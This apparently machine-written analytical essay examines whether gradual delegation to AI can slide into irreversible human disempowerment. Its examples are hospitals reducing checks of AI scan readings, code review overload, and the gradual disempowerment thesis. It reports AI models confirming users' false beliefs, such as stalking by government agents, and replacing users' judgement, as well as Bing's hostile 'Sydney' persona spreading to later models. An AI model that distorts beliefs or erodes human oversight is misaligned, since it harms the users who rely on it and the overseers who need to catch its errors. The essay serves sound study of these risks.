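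In another respect, the man in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* is better off than we are. He may try out any setting at the start of each week before returning to his own, so he knows exactly how bad setting 1,000 would be. A hospital can switch off its AI for a day to see how the staff cope, but it cannot try out a future in which nobody has trained as a doctor for 30 years. People might also feel quite comfortable after losing control, whereas the self-torturer could hardly fail to notice his pain.

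### The railway to Ithaca

The self-torturer makes all his choices himself, but many people's choices can also add up to something that none of them wanted, as the economist Alfred Kahn described in *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966). Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example. In the 1950s, the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to keep the line open and closed it in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. The commuters had only ever chosen how to make one journey at a time, but the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all.

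Suppose the line was losing $40,000 a year, and 2,000 residents would each have paid $30 a year to know they could take a train when it snowed. Their combined $60,000 would have more than covered the loss. But the railway sold only journeys, and no resident could save the line by buying one more ticket.

People could lose skills in the same way. A publisher might use AI to translate a manual because it is cheaper. If most other customers do the same, fewer people will train as translators. Years later, a court may need someone to check an AI's translation of a witness's evidence and find that nobody can. None of the customers chose to abolish the profession, and each may have made a sensible choice. Willpower might help the self-torturer, but it would not have helped these customers, who needed a way to decide together whether to keep some translators in work, for example by voting to pay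 for their training.

Kahn's example supports premise 1 better than the others. One resident's drive to work on Monday did not make driving much more attractive on Tuesday. The closure was not a catastrophe either, because people could still reach Ithaca by road. The example shows that people can lose something valuable without choosing to, but it does not show that they could lose everything or that the loss could be permanent.

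### A hospital that checks fewer scans

Suppose an AI system at a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year, and a radiologist checks every one. The hospital then reduces the share that radiologists check from 100% to 0% in 20 cuts of five percentage points. Each check takes three minutes, so each cut frees 250 hours a year for other patients. The AI makes a serious mistake in one scan in 1,000, and radiologists notice half of the mistakes in the scans they check. Each cut therefore lets through another 2.5 mistakes a year. The cut is reasonable if the radiologists can do more good with the extra 250 hours than those mistakes do harm.

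On the logical reading, a hospital that accepts the first cut has no principled reason to refuse the others, because each has the same benefit and the same drawback. This would be true if nothing else mattered, but then checking no scans at all would be the best policy, and nobody should fear it. The cuts can lead to disaster only if something gets worse along the way.

One thing that gets worse is the hospital's ability to notice when the AI changes. Suppose a software update introduces a new fault that makes the AI misread another one scan in 1,000, and radiologists again notice half of the cases they check:

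| Scans checked | Hours freed each year | Average time until a radiologist notices the fault | Average number of scans misread by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 7 days | 2 |
| 95% | 250 | 8 days | 2 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 15 days | 4 |
| 25% | 3,750 | 29 days | 8 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 73 days | 20 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 146 days | 40 |
| 0% | 5,000 | Never | No limit |

The first cut delays the discovery by less than half a day, while the cut from 10% to 5% delays it by 73 days. After the last cut, the hospital will learn of the fault only if someone traces it back from the patients who become ill. So the hospital has a principled reason to stop cutting before it reaches 0%. It might decide that radiologists should find such a fault within a month on average, which would mean checking about 25% of scans. A limit of 24% or 26% would work about as well, but that doesn't justify ending the checks altogether.

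On the causal reading, the hospital may slide all the way down even though it has a good reason to stop. After each cut it employs fewer radiologists, they get less practice, and it comes to rely on the savings. It may also misread its records. When radiologists check every scan, they find 50 of the AI's ordinary mistakes a year, but when they check 10%, they find only five. A manager who looks only at these totals may think the AI has become ten times as reliable and propose another cut. She could avoid this error by dividing the mistakes found by the scans checked.

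The causal reading needs evidence about how likely each cut is. If each of the 20 cuts has a 95% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the hospital has about a 36% chance of making them all. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to about 82%. Slightly more pressure on managers can therefore make the full series of cuts much more likely.

Even if this hospital stopped checking scans, it could still send them to another hospital that had kept its radiologists. A catastrophe on the scale that Kaczynski imagined would happen only if nearly all hospitals, banks, courts and armies stopped checking AI's work, and too few skilled people remained anywhere to help them recover. Hospitals with the same AI and the same budget problems might well stop checking together, but a government could also prevent this with a single rule.

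### What the argument would justify

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous, and even giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which came before the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. But biological weapons benefit nobody in peacetime, while an AI system that reads scans can help patients from its first day. If the hospital refused even the first cut, it would give up all 5,000 hours it could have freed, compared with only 1,250 if it stopped at 25%. It is also too late to refuse the first delegation to machines, since they have been flying planes and trading shares for decades, and anyone who wants to refuse a later step has to explain why people should stop there.

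A single company also achieves little by refusing if competition drives the slide, as in the example of Hammer Co. So if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about competition, their argument supports rules that bind everyone. But they doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary halt in AI development, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They would rather have countries deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats might prevent a race to build a superintelligence, but they would not stop gradual changes such as hospitals checking fewer scans.

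A second response is to fix a limit in advance, as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Governments could enforce the caps because computing power is easy to measure and only a few companies make the specialised chips. He would set the caps before anyone builds the most dangerous systems, because a developer that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it. Below the caps, he would encourage "Tool AI", which could still advance medicine and science but would not combine great intelligence, broad abilities and a high degree of independence.

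Aguirre's caps would do more against superintelligence than against a drift into dependence. A hospital could stop checking the work of an AI system far below any cap. To prevent that, people would have to limit delegation itself. They could require hospitals to check a minimum share of scans, or to show once a year that they can work for a week without AI.

A fixed limit can also become too strict. If the AI became ten times as reliable, checking 25% of scans might waste time that radiologists could spend on sicker patients. But if the hospital changed its limit whenever it wanted to save money, the limit would not constrain it. According to White, Quinn thought that a person should stick to a reasonable plan unless he learns something he did not foresee when he made it. The hospital could follow the same rule and lower its limit only after independent tests had shown that the AI had improved,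 not because of a budget deficit.

The least demanding response is to let delegation continue and watch the trend, which gives up no benefits for now. This makes sense only for people who doubt premise 3. If people will not stop in time whatever they see, watching achieves nothing, just as the self-torturer gains nothing by reading the number on his dial. A hospital that still checks 95% of its scans has time to watch, because it could reverse the first cut within weeks. But it should also set its limit at that stage, while it still employs enough radiologists to work out what the limit should be.

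## Why one handover leads to the next

A hospital that stops checking 5% of its scans may never reduce its checks further. The slippery-slope argument works only if something pushes the hospital to check even fewer scans. According to premise 2, each delegation makes the next one more likely or harder to refuse.

A yearly rise in delegation doesn't prove that one handover causes the next, because AI may simply be getting better or cheaper. Similarly, the same public mood may have led to both gun registration and gun confiscation, without one causing the other. To test whether early handovers cause later ones, we could compare a company that delegated early with similar companies that did not, or trace how decisions to delegate were made inside one company.

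People who fear a slide into dependence on AI usually point to four such links: competition, loss of skill, more work than people can check, and habit. The first three change how hard the next step is to take, much as a gun register makes confiscation easier in Volokh's example. Habit changes people's attitudes.

### Competition

Suppose two agencies use AI to translate leaflets for patients, and each employs people to review the translations. An agency that dismisses its reviewers can charge less and take customers from its rival. If both dismiss them, neither wins customers from the other. Prices are lower, and both agencies lose money putting right the mistakes that reviewers would have caught. Their yearly profits, in units of $100,000, are:

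| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| A drops review | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 7 by dismissing its own and 5 by keeping them. If B dismisses its reviewers, A earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by keeping its own. So A does better without reviewers whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both dismiss their reviewers and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

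The game explains why both agencies end up without reviewers, but not why one agency's step would cause the other's, since each would drop review whatever the other did. A gains 2 by dropping review before B does, but only 1 by dropping it afterwards. Premise 2 fits a different kind of owner, who is content with 5 and would never dismiss her reviewers to earn 7, but who needs to earn 3 a year to repay a loan. If her rival drops review, her profit falls to 2, and she must do the same or close. The owner of Hammer Co. was in this position.

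Repeated play can save the reviewers. Suppose each agency keeps review until it sees that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. Let *p* be the chance, each year, that the two will still be competing the year after. An agency that keeps review expects to earn 5/(1 − *p*) in total. If it drops review now, it earns 7 this year and 3 in each later year, for an expected total of

7 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*).

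An agency does at least as well by keeping review as by dropping it if *p* is ½ or more. At *p* = 0.8, it expects 25 from keeping review and 19 from dropping it. But customers and rivals can't easily see whether anyone reviewed a leaflet. If a rival takes two years to notice, keeping review does at least as well only if *p* is at least 0.71. Even when *p* is high enough, both agencies will drop review if each expects the other to.

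Liability changes the payoffs directly. If unreviewed leaflets cost an agency more than 2 a year in damages on average, dropping review is no longer profitable, whatever the rival does. But a patient who took the wrong dose can win damages only if someone traces the error to the translation. If an agency loses such a case once in ten years, the damages have to exceed 20 to make dropping review unprofitable.

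A regulator could also require both agencies to keep their reviewers. If inspectors catch an agency operating without reviewers in one year out of four, the fine has to exceed 8 to deter this. Each agency would earn 5 under this rule instead of 3, so both have a reason to ask for it, as long as it also applies to new competitors.

These results depend on the payoffs. If customers could recognise a good translation and would pay for it, the only agency to drop review might earn 4 instead of 7, so it would have no reason to drop it. If the AI hardly ever made mistakes, two agencies without reviewers might earn 6 each, and nobody would need to preserve review.

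Some employers press their staff to delegate work to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the online-shopping company Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. But these examples do not show that either company acted because a rival had done so first.

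Adoption figures suggest that most firms can still refuse. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that large firms were moving faster. 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. If delegation gave firms as large an advantage as it gives the translation agencies, more of them would probably report such an effect. The figures therefore show that delegation is growing, but the claim that one firm's delegation forces others to follow still rests mainly on the theory.

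### Loss of skill

If people get worse at the tasks they leave to AI, taking a task back becomes harder. They then have a stronger reason to leave it with the AI and to accept whatever new terms or errors come with it.

Four clinics in Poland gave researchers a chance to test this when, in late 2021, they began using an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics turned the tool on or off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

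All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. With the tool on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than before it arrived. Someone who compared only the examinations done after it arrived would have concluded that the tool helped.

The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University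 of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

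| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

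Both results may be right. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using the tool. If so, a clinic would do badly on the day its AI failed but recover if the AI stayed off.

Other research adds little support for a permanent loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skills in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about that study, called the result reassuring. But doctors may have improved with practice over the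 three years, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

If people do lose skills, this links one delegation to the next by making it harder to go back. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this happens, since none of them measured whether clinics went on to hand more work to AI. The Norwegian clinics took a task back without apparent difficulty, but theirs was an easy case. The researchers had planned the removal from the start, and every doctor had learned to work without the tool and had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A clinic that trained its doctors with the tool always on might find it much harder to switch off.

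### More work than people can check

At most software companies, a colleague checks a programmer's code before it goes into the product. If AI helps programmers write code faster, their colleagues have more to check. They can let the backlog grow, check less carefully, or give the checking to AI as well, in which case the first handover has led to a second.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier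 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also wrote comments on fewer of them, 21% instead of 39%. These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests that the company handled before, the figures imply roughly the following:

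| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more code than ever, but the amount that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold. Having a person review everything had also become harder. At first, the company would have had to review 11 more pull requests for every 100. By April 2026 that number had risen to 99, and its reviewers already had twice their old load.

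Heavy workloads seem to explain this better than too much trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. They also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first review.

The merge rate changed little, from 91% of pull requests to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. One reading is that the delegation was sensible because AI wrote code about as good as people's, AI reviewers caught about as many faults, and engineers had been spending time on unnecessary checks. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which supports this reading.

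But quality could have declined without changing these figures. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if the people deciding what to merge have become less strict. Programmers undo a change only after someone notices that it has caused trouble, and fewer people were reading the code. Some faults also make software harder to maintain years later without breaking anything now. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out a slower decline. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers read a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed.

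This company provides the best evidence for premise 2, because we can follow the steps from AI-written code to overloaded reviewers to AI review. But He and colleagues only describe the trend in reviewing, and had no similar company without AI for comparison. AI reviewers may have spread partly because they improved or became cheaper in the same months. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and didn't limit what developers could spend on AI tools. Their average monthly spending on one of these tools rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, which other employers might not tolerate. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never adopted the tools, although some may have left before the tools arrived.

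Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Among pull requests without traces of AI, the share reviewed by people stayed at about 80%, its level in early 2024. This share should have fallen too if AI had overwhelmed reviewers everywhere. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout the period.

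According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), open-source developers close most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from people. Developers still merged the agents' pull requests faster, perhaps because the changes were smaller or simpler.

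AI companies report much more delegation. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself and used its own models to judge how much Claude leads. The figures show delegation growing very fast, but not whether the early delegations caused the later ones or Claude simply got better.

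The computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West worry that people will fall behind in understanding AI as well as in checking it. In a *Science* editorial described in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), they argue that people have less and less time to keep AI intelligible, after which they may depend on systems they don't understand well and can't govern. This could begin, for example, with reviewers approving code without reading it closely, though the editorial is a warning and doesn't measure whether this is happening.

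### Habit and trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its record justifies. A pharmacist may overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because her software raised no alarm, or change a correct dose because it raised a false one. After months of finding nothing wrong, she may check less often. If she then catches fewer of the software's mistakes, she may overrate it, as the hospital manager did by looking only at the total number of mistakes found, and let it handle more.

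Laboratory experiments support the first part of this story. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them. In another, people checking mammograms for breast cancer did worse when they expected AI support. These experiments suggest that people look less carefully when they think AI is also checking, but they were too short to show whether these people then delegate more.

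Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions looked for signs of excessive trust in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- It could distort the user's beliefs, as when Claude confirmed that government agents were stalking someone.
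- It could replace the user's moral judgement, as when Claude declared a partner "toxic" and the user accepted the verdict.
- It could replace the user's own actions, as when Claude wrote every message to a romantic interest and the user sent them unchanged.

No person read all these conversations. One version of Claude removed the plainly irrelevant ones, such as technical questions, and a more capable version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier could meet it while often grading mild cases as moderate.

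Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures measure risk, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had occurred. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

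Moderate and severe risks became more common from late 2024 to late 2025 in a different set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had chosen to rate. The mix of people who rate conversations may have changed over the year. For example, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. But the risks also rose within the most personal subjects, so a shift in subject alone does not explain the trend.

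Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. If companies train their models on such ratings and the models then encourage people to delegate more, one delegation could lead to the next. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with a *preference model*, a program that developers use during training to score a model's answers. When they selected the answers it scored highest, the share of disempowering answers changed little, so the preference model did little to prevent the problem but did not drive a slide either.

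Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who has GPS loses nothing important if she can no longer navigate by the stars, but she does lose something important if she can no longer tell what she thinks of her husband without asking Claude.

The most direct test of premise 2 is whether people handed over more as a conversation went on. When Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, most conversations escalated, with the user building on each confirmation. When people asked Claude to make moral judgements or decide what they should do, the most common pattern was that they kept bringing it decisions but not more serious ones, though a substantial number escalated. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether people escalated across conversations, for example by first asking Claude to write a text message and months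 later asking it whether to get divorced.

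## What happens when institutions no longer need people

A woman who asks Claude whether to get divorced may give up some control over her own life, but everyone could be worse off if employers, tax offices and armies hand their work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and these institutions no longer would. Their argument mainly supports premise 4 of the slippery-slope argument, that delegation ends in a catastrophe people cannot undo.

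Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues released the full paper in January 2025. *Position* (2025), their 11-page version for the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, makes the same case. The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and none seizes power.

### Six claims

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
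2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend on AI instead, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
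5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people become disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. They might not even be able to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The second claim is the central one. A mine owner who needs miners has to keep them alive and fit enough to dig, even if he doesn't care about them and they have no vote. People easily overlook this protection because they have always had it. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in January 2026.

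An institution's need for people protects them only weakly, because it limits how badly the institution treats them but doesn't make it treat them well. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive but also a reason to stop them from leaving. Many countries do support pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners can still vote and often have children who work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments and economies have done terrible things, but argue that systems that ran on people eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

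Duvenaud illustrates the fourth claim with short online videos. Viewers regret the hours they spend on them, and many producers would rather make something better but would lose their audience if they did. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not help, because each would use it to make videos even harder to stop watching. The tobacco industry illustrates the fifth claim. For decades it used its money to influence the law and people's attitudes to smoking.

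### The economy

When you buy a coffee, you pay farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, who spend their wages on things that other people make. Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much of the American economy works this way. About 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that they say has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The first figure describes who receives the country's income and the second describes how it is spent, so they should not be added together.

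If AI did the work, most wages would stop and people would have much less to spend. They would also lose ways of putting pressure on companies, since strikes work only if companies need the strikers, and boycotts do little if the boycotters have no money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but an accountant still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that decision as well.

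Besides competition between firms, they describe other pressures on employers to switch to AI. A company needs years to train an expert but can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll tax that do not apply to machines. And people may stop preparing for jobs before AI can do them. If students expect AI to read scans by the time they qualify, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then have to buy the AI.

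Wages could rise for years before they fell. In a simple model in the paper, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over every task within a fixed time, and wages grow at first but collapse before AI has taken over the last task. A much simpler example shows how this can happen. Imagine an economy that makes only chairs. Each chair takes ten different tasks of one hour each. There are 100 people and 450 machines, and each worker earns what one more hour of work would add to the output:

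| Tasks machines can do | Chairs made per hour | A worker's hourly pay, in chairs | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 10 of 10 | 55 | 0.1 | 18% |

When machines do eight of the ten tasks, each chair takes only two hours of human work. People are scarce, while 50 machines stand idle, so their owners can charge almost nothing for them. Once machines can do nine tasks, the last task occupies only 55 people. The other 45 do work that machines also do, so they earn only what it costs to rent a machine. Since any of them could do the last task too, everyone's pay falls to that level.

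Output is highest after wages have collapsed, so someone who looked only at GDP would see nothing wrong. The timing of the collapse also depends on how many machines there are. With 4,500 machines, workers would earn one chair per hour when machines could do nine tasks, and their pay would collapse only once machines could do the tenth too. So rising wages today do not refute the argument. But if machines were that plentiful and could never do the tenth task, people would keep earning good wages.

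### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of *comparative advantage*, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can process 60 invoices or write 30 letters in an hour, while a person can process one invoice or write two letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI system could process two invoices, but the person could process only half of one. She and the AI system's owner therefore both gain if the owner buys letters from her at a price between the value of processing half an invoice and the value of processing two.

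Someone who can process four invoices an hour can find a job, but she can earn at most what that work is worth. If competition between AI systems pushes the price of processing an invoice down to one cent, she earns no more than four cents an hour.

Duvenaud accepts the principle but argues that employing people may be more trouble than it is worth. If an AI system needs five minutes to check the person's two letters but only four to write them itself, using the person's work takes longer. Duvenaud points out that employers do not want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids it anyway. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people, he expects hospitals to see human surgeons in much the same way.

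Comparative advantage implies that people could have something to sell, but not that they could earn enough to live on. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, agreed with economists that mass unemployment might take a long time, but thought this would only delay the problem. Some people might keep their jobs because customers want a human priest or footballer, but those customers would still need an income.

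### Owning the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that people could live without wages if they owned the machines. If AI systems are paid no wages, all the income they generate goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems were paid wages, companies could quickly build more of them, and competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

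Davidson expects a small number of people to end up with most of the wealth, but he sees no reason why all people should lose it. He also doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an investor can compete just as well by telling an AI system to make him as much money as possible and never checking on it.

Duvenaud replies that owners can miss a boom. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they received little of the wealth it created. Ordinary savers might miss the AI boom too, because most of the big AI companies were still private when he spoke and the average person could not buy their shares. Someone who lives on her shares and loses them also cannot start again by earning more, as a worker can. In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit added that people own property only as long as the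 state enforces their rights to it.

The aristocrats lost out to other people, so their example fits Davidson's prediction better than the paper's. For all people to lose control, the owners would have to lose it too. Kulveit suggests how this could happen by comparing owners to the British monarch. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today HM Revenue and Customs collects the duties in the king's name, but he has hardly any say over them. Similarly, a shareholder could receive dividends for decades from a company whose AI managers she could neither understand nor replace.

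### The state

States have needed people to pay taxes and fight wars. Duvenaud repeats the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets had become stronger than knights supported by poorly armed peasants, and musket armies needed educated soldiers. The Prussian elite did not want to give ordinary people more power, but competition with other states forced them to. Duvenaud suggests that this process could reverse once states no longer need educated citizens. But people who already have votes, courts and schools can defend them more easily than Prussian peasants could demand them.

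Kulveit and colleagues focus first on taxes. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they then earn more. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would lose this reason.

Soldiers and police officers also limit what a government can do. If it treats the population they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Armed machines that obeyed the government would not refuse, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it started. Duvenaud mentions the Canadian lorry drivers who protested against a vaccine rule during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could block part of the capital because they had large lorries. In a country with driverless lorries, the government would have fewer drivers to negotiate with.

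### Oil money

The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its revenue from sources such as oil exports and relies less on taxing its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Duvenaud gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the royal family have comfortable jobs with little real work but can lose those jobs if they cause trouble.

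Norway is a counterexample, since it also has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most stable democracies. Duvenaud calls it an example of the same thing done well. Norway already had a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the wealth, at least in the short and medium term. So oil money does not by itself determine how a state treats its people. A democracy that expects AI to provide most of its revenue should therefore decide how to share the money while voters still have the power to insist on it.

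Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to teach in its schools and serve in its army. Saudi Arabia also needs human soldiers. No government has ever been able to do without people altogether, so the comparison suggests how institutions might change but not how much.

### Voters and kings

People might lose their jobs but keep the right to vote. Wiblin doubted that Britain would become autocratic just because machines did the work, since most British people would still want to live in a democracy. Duvenaud agreed that it would not happen immediately. He expects elections to continue while voters get less and less of what they vote for. Candidates would promise to protect human jobs, then find no workable way to slow automation.

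Duvenaud also expects unemployed people to protest more, because they would have free time and depend on the government for money. Governments would then restrict protest to stay in control. Wiblin noted the tension in people losing their political freedom because they had become such effective campaigners, and Duvenaud said that this was what he meant. His prediction holds only if governments win this struggle, which depends on whether they still need human soldiers and police officers.

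Davidson accepts that citizens could lose influence over the state but doubts that its leaders would. In reply, Kulveit returns to the British king, who has many formal powers but little real power. A commenter on the essay objected that kings did not lose their power gradually. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, Louis XVI was executed in France, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. If that is right, the example fits a sudden takeover better than a gradual one.

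Kulveit also asks whom the government's AI systems would serve. If they served the state in general, the president would merely approve what they had decided. If they served the president personally, he would become a dictator, and officials and citizens would fight this. Davidson replied that presidents would foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. This is convincing if the president understands the systems well enough to change them, but if he succeeded, citizens would have lost control to him.

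### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to organisms that live in human hosts. Some help their hosts, as a good recipe does. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the harm they can do is limited because a custom that ruins a community usually disappears with it. Duvenaud's most extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, by his account, rejected violence and sex. The sect died out partly because of its customs and partly because of a crusade against it.

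AI could remove this limit. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed in it. Ideas could also change too quickly for people to learn which ones are dangerous, as they slowly did with spam and online propaganda.

An early case of a personality spreading from one AI model to others began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which another company built, easily adopts Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm and spread mainly because people talked about it, so the case does not show that ideas can already spread without people.

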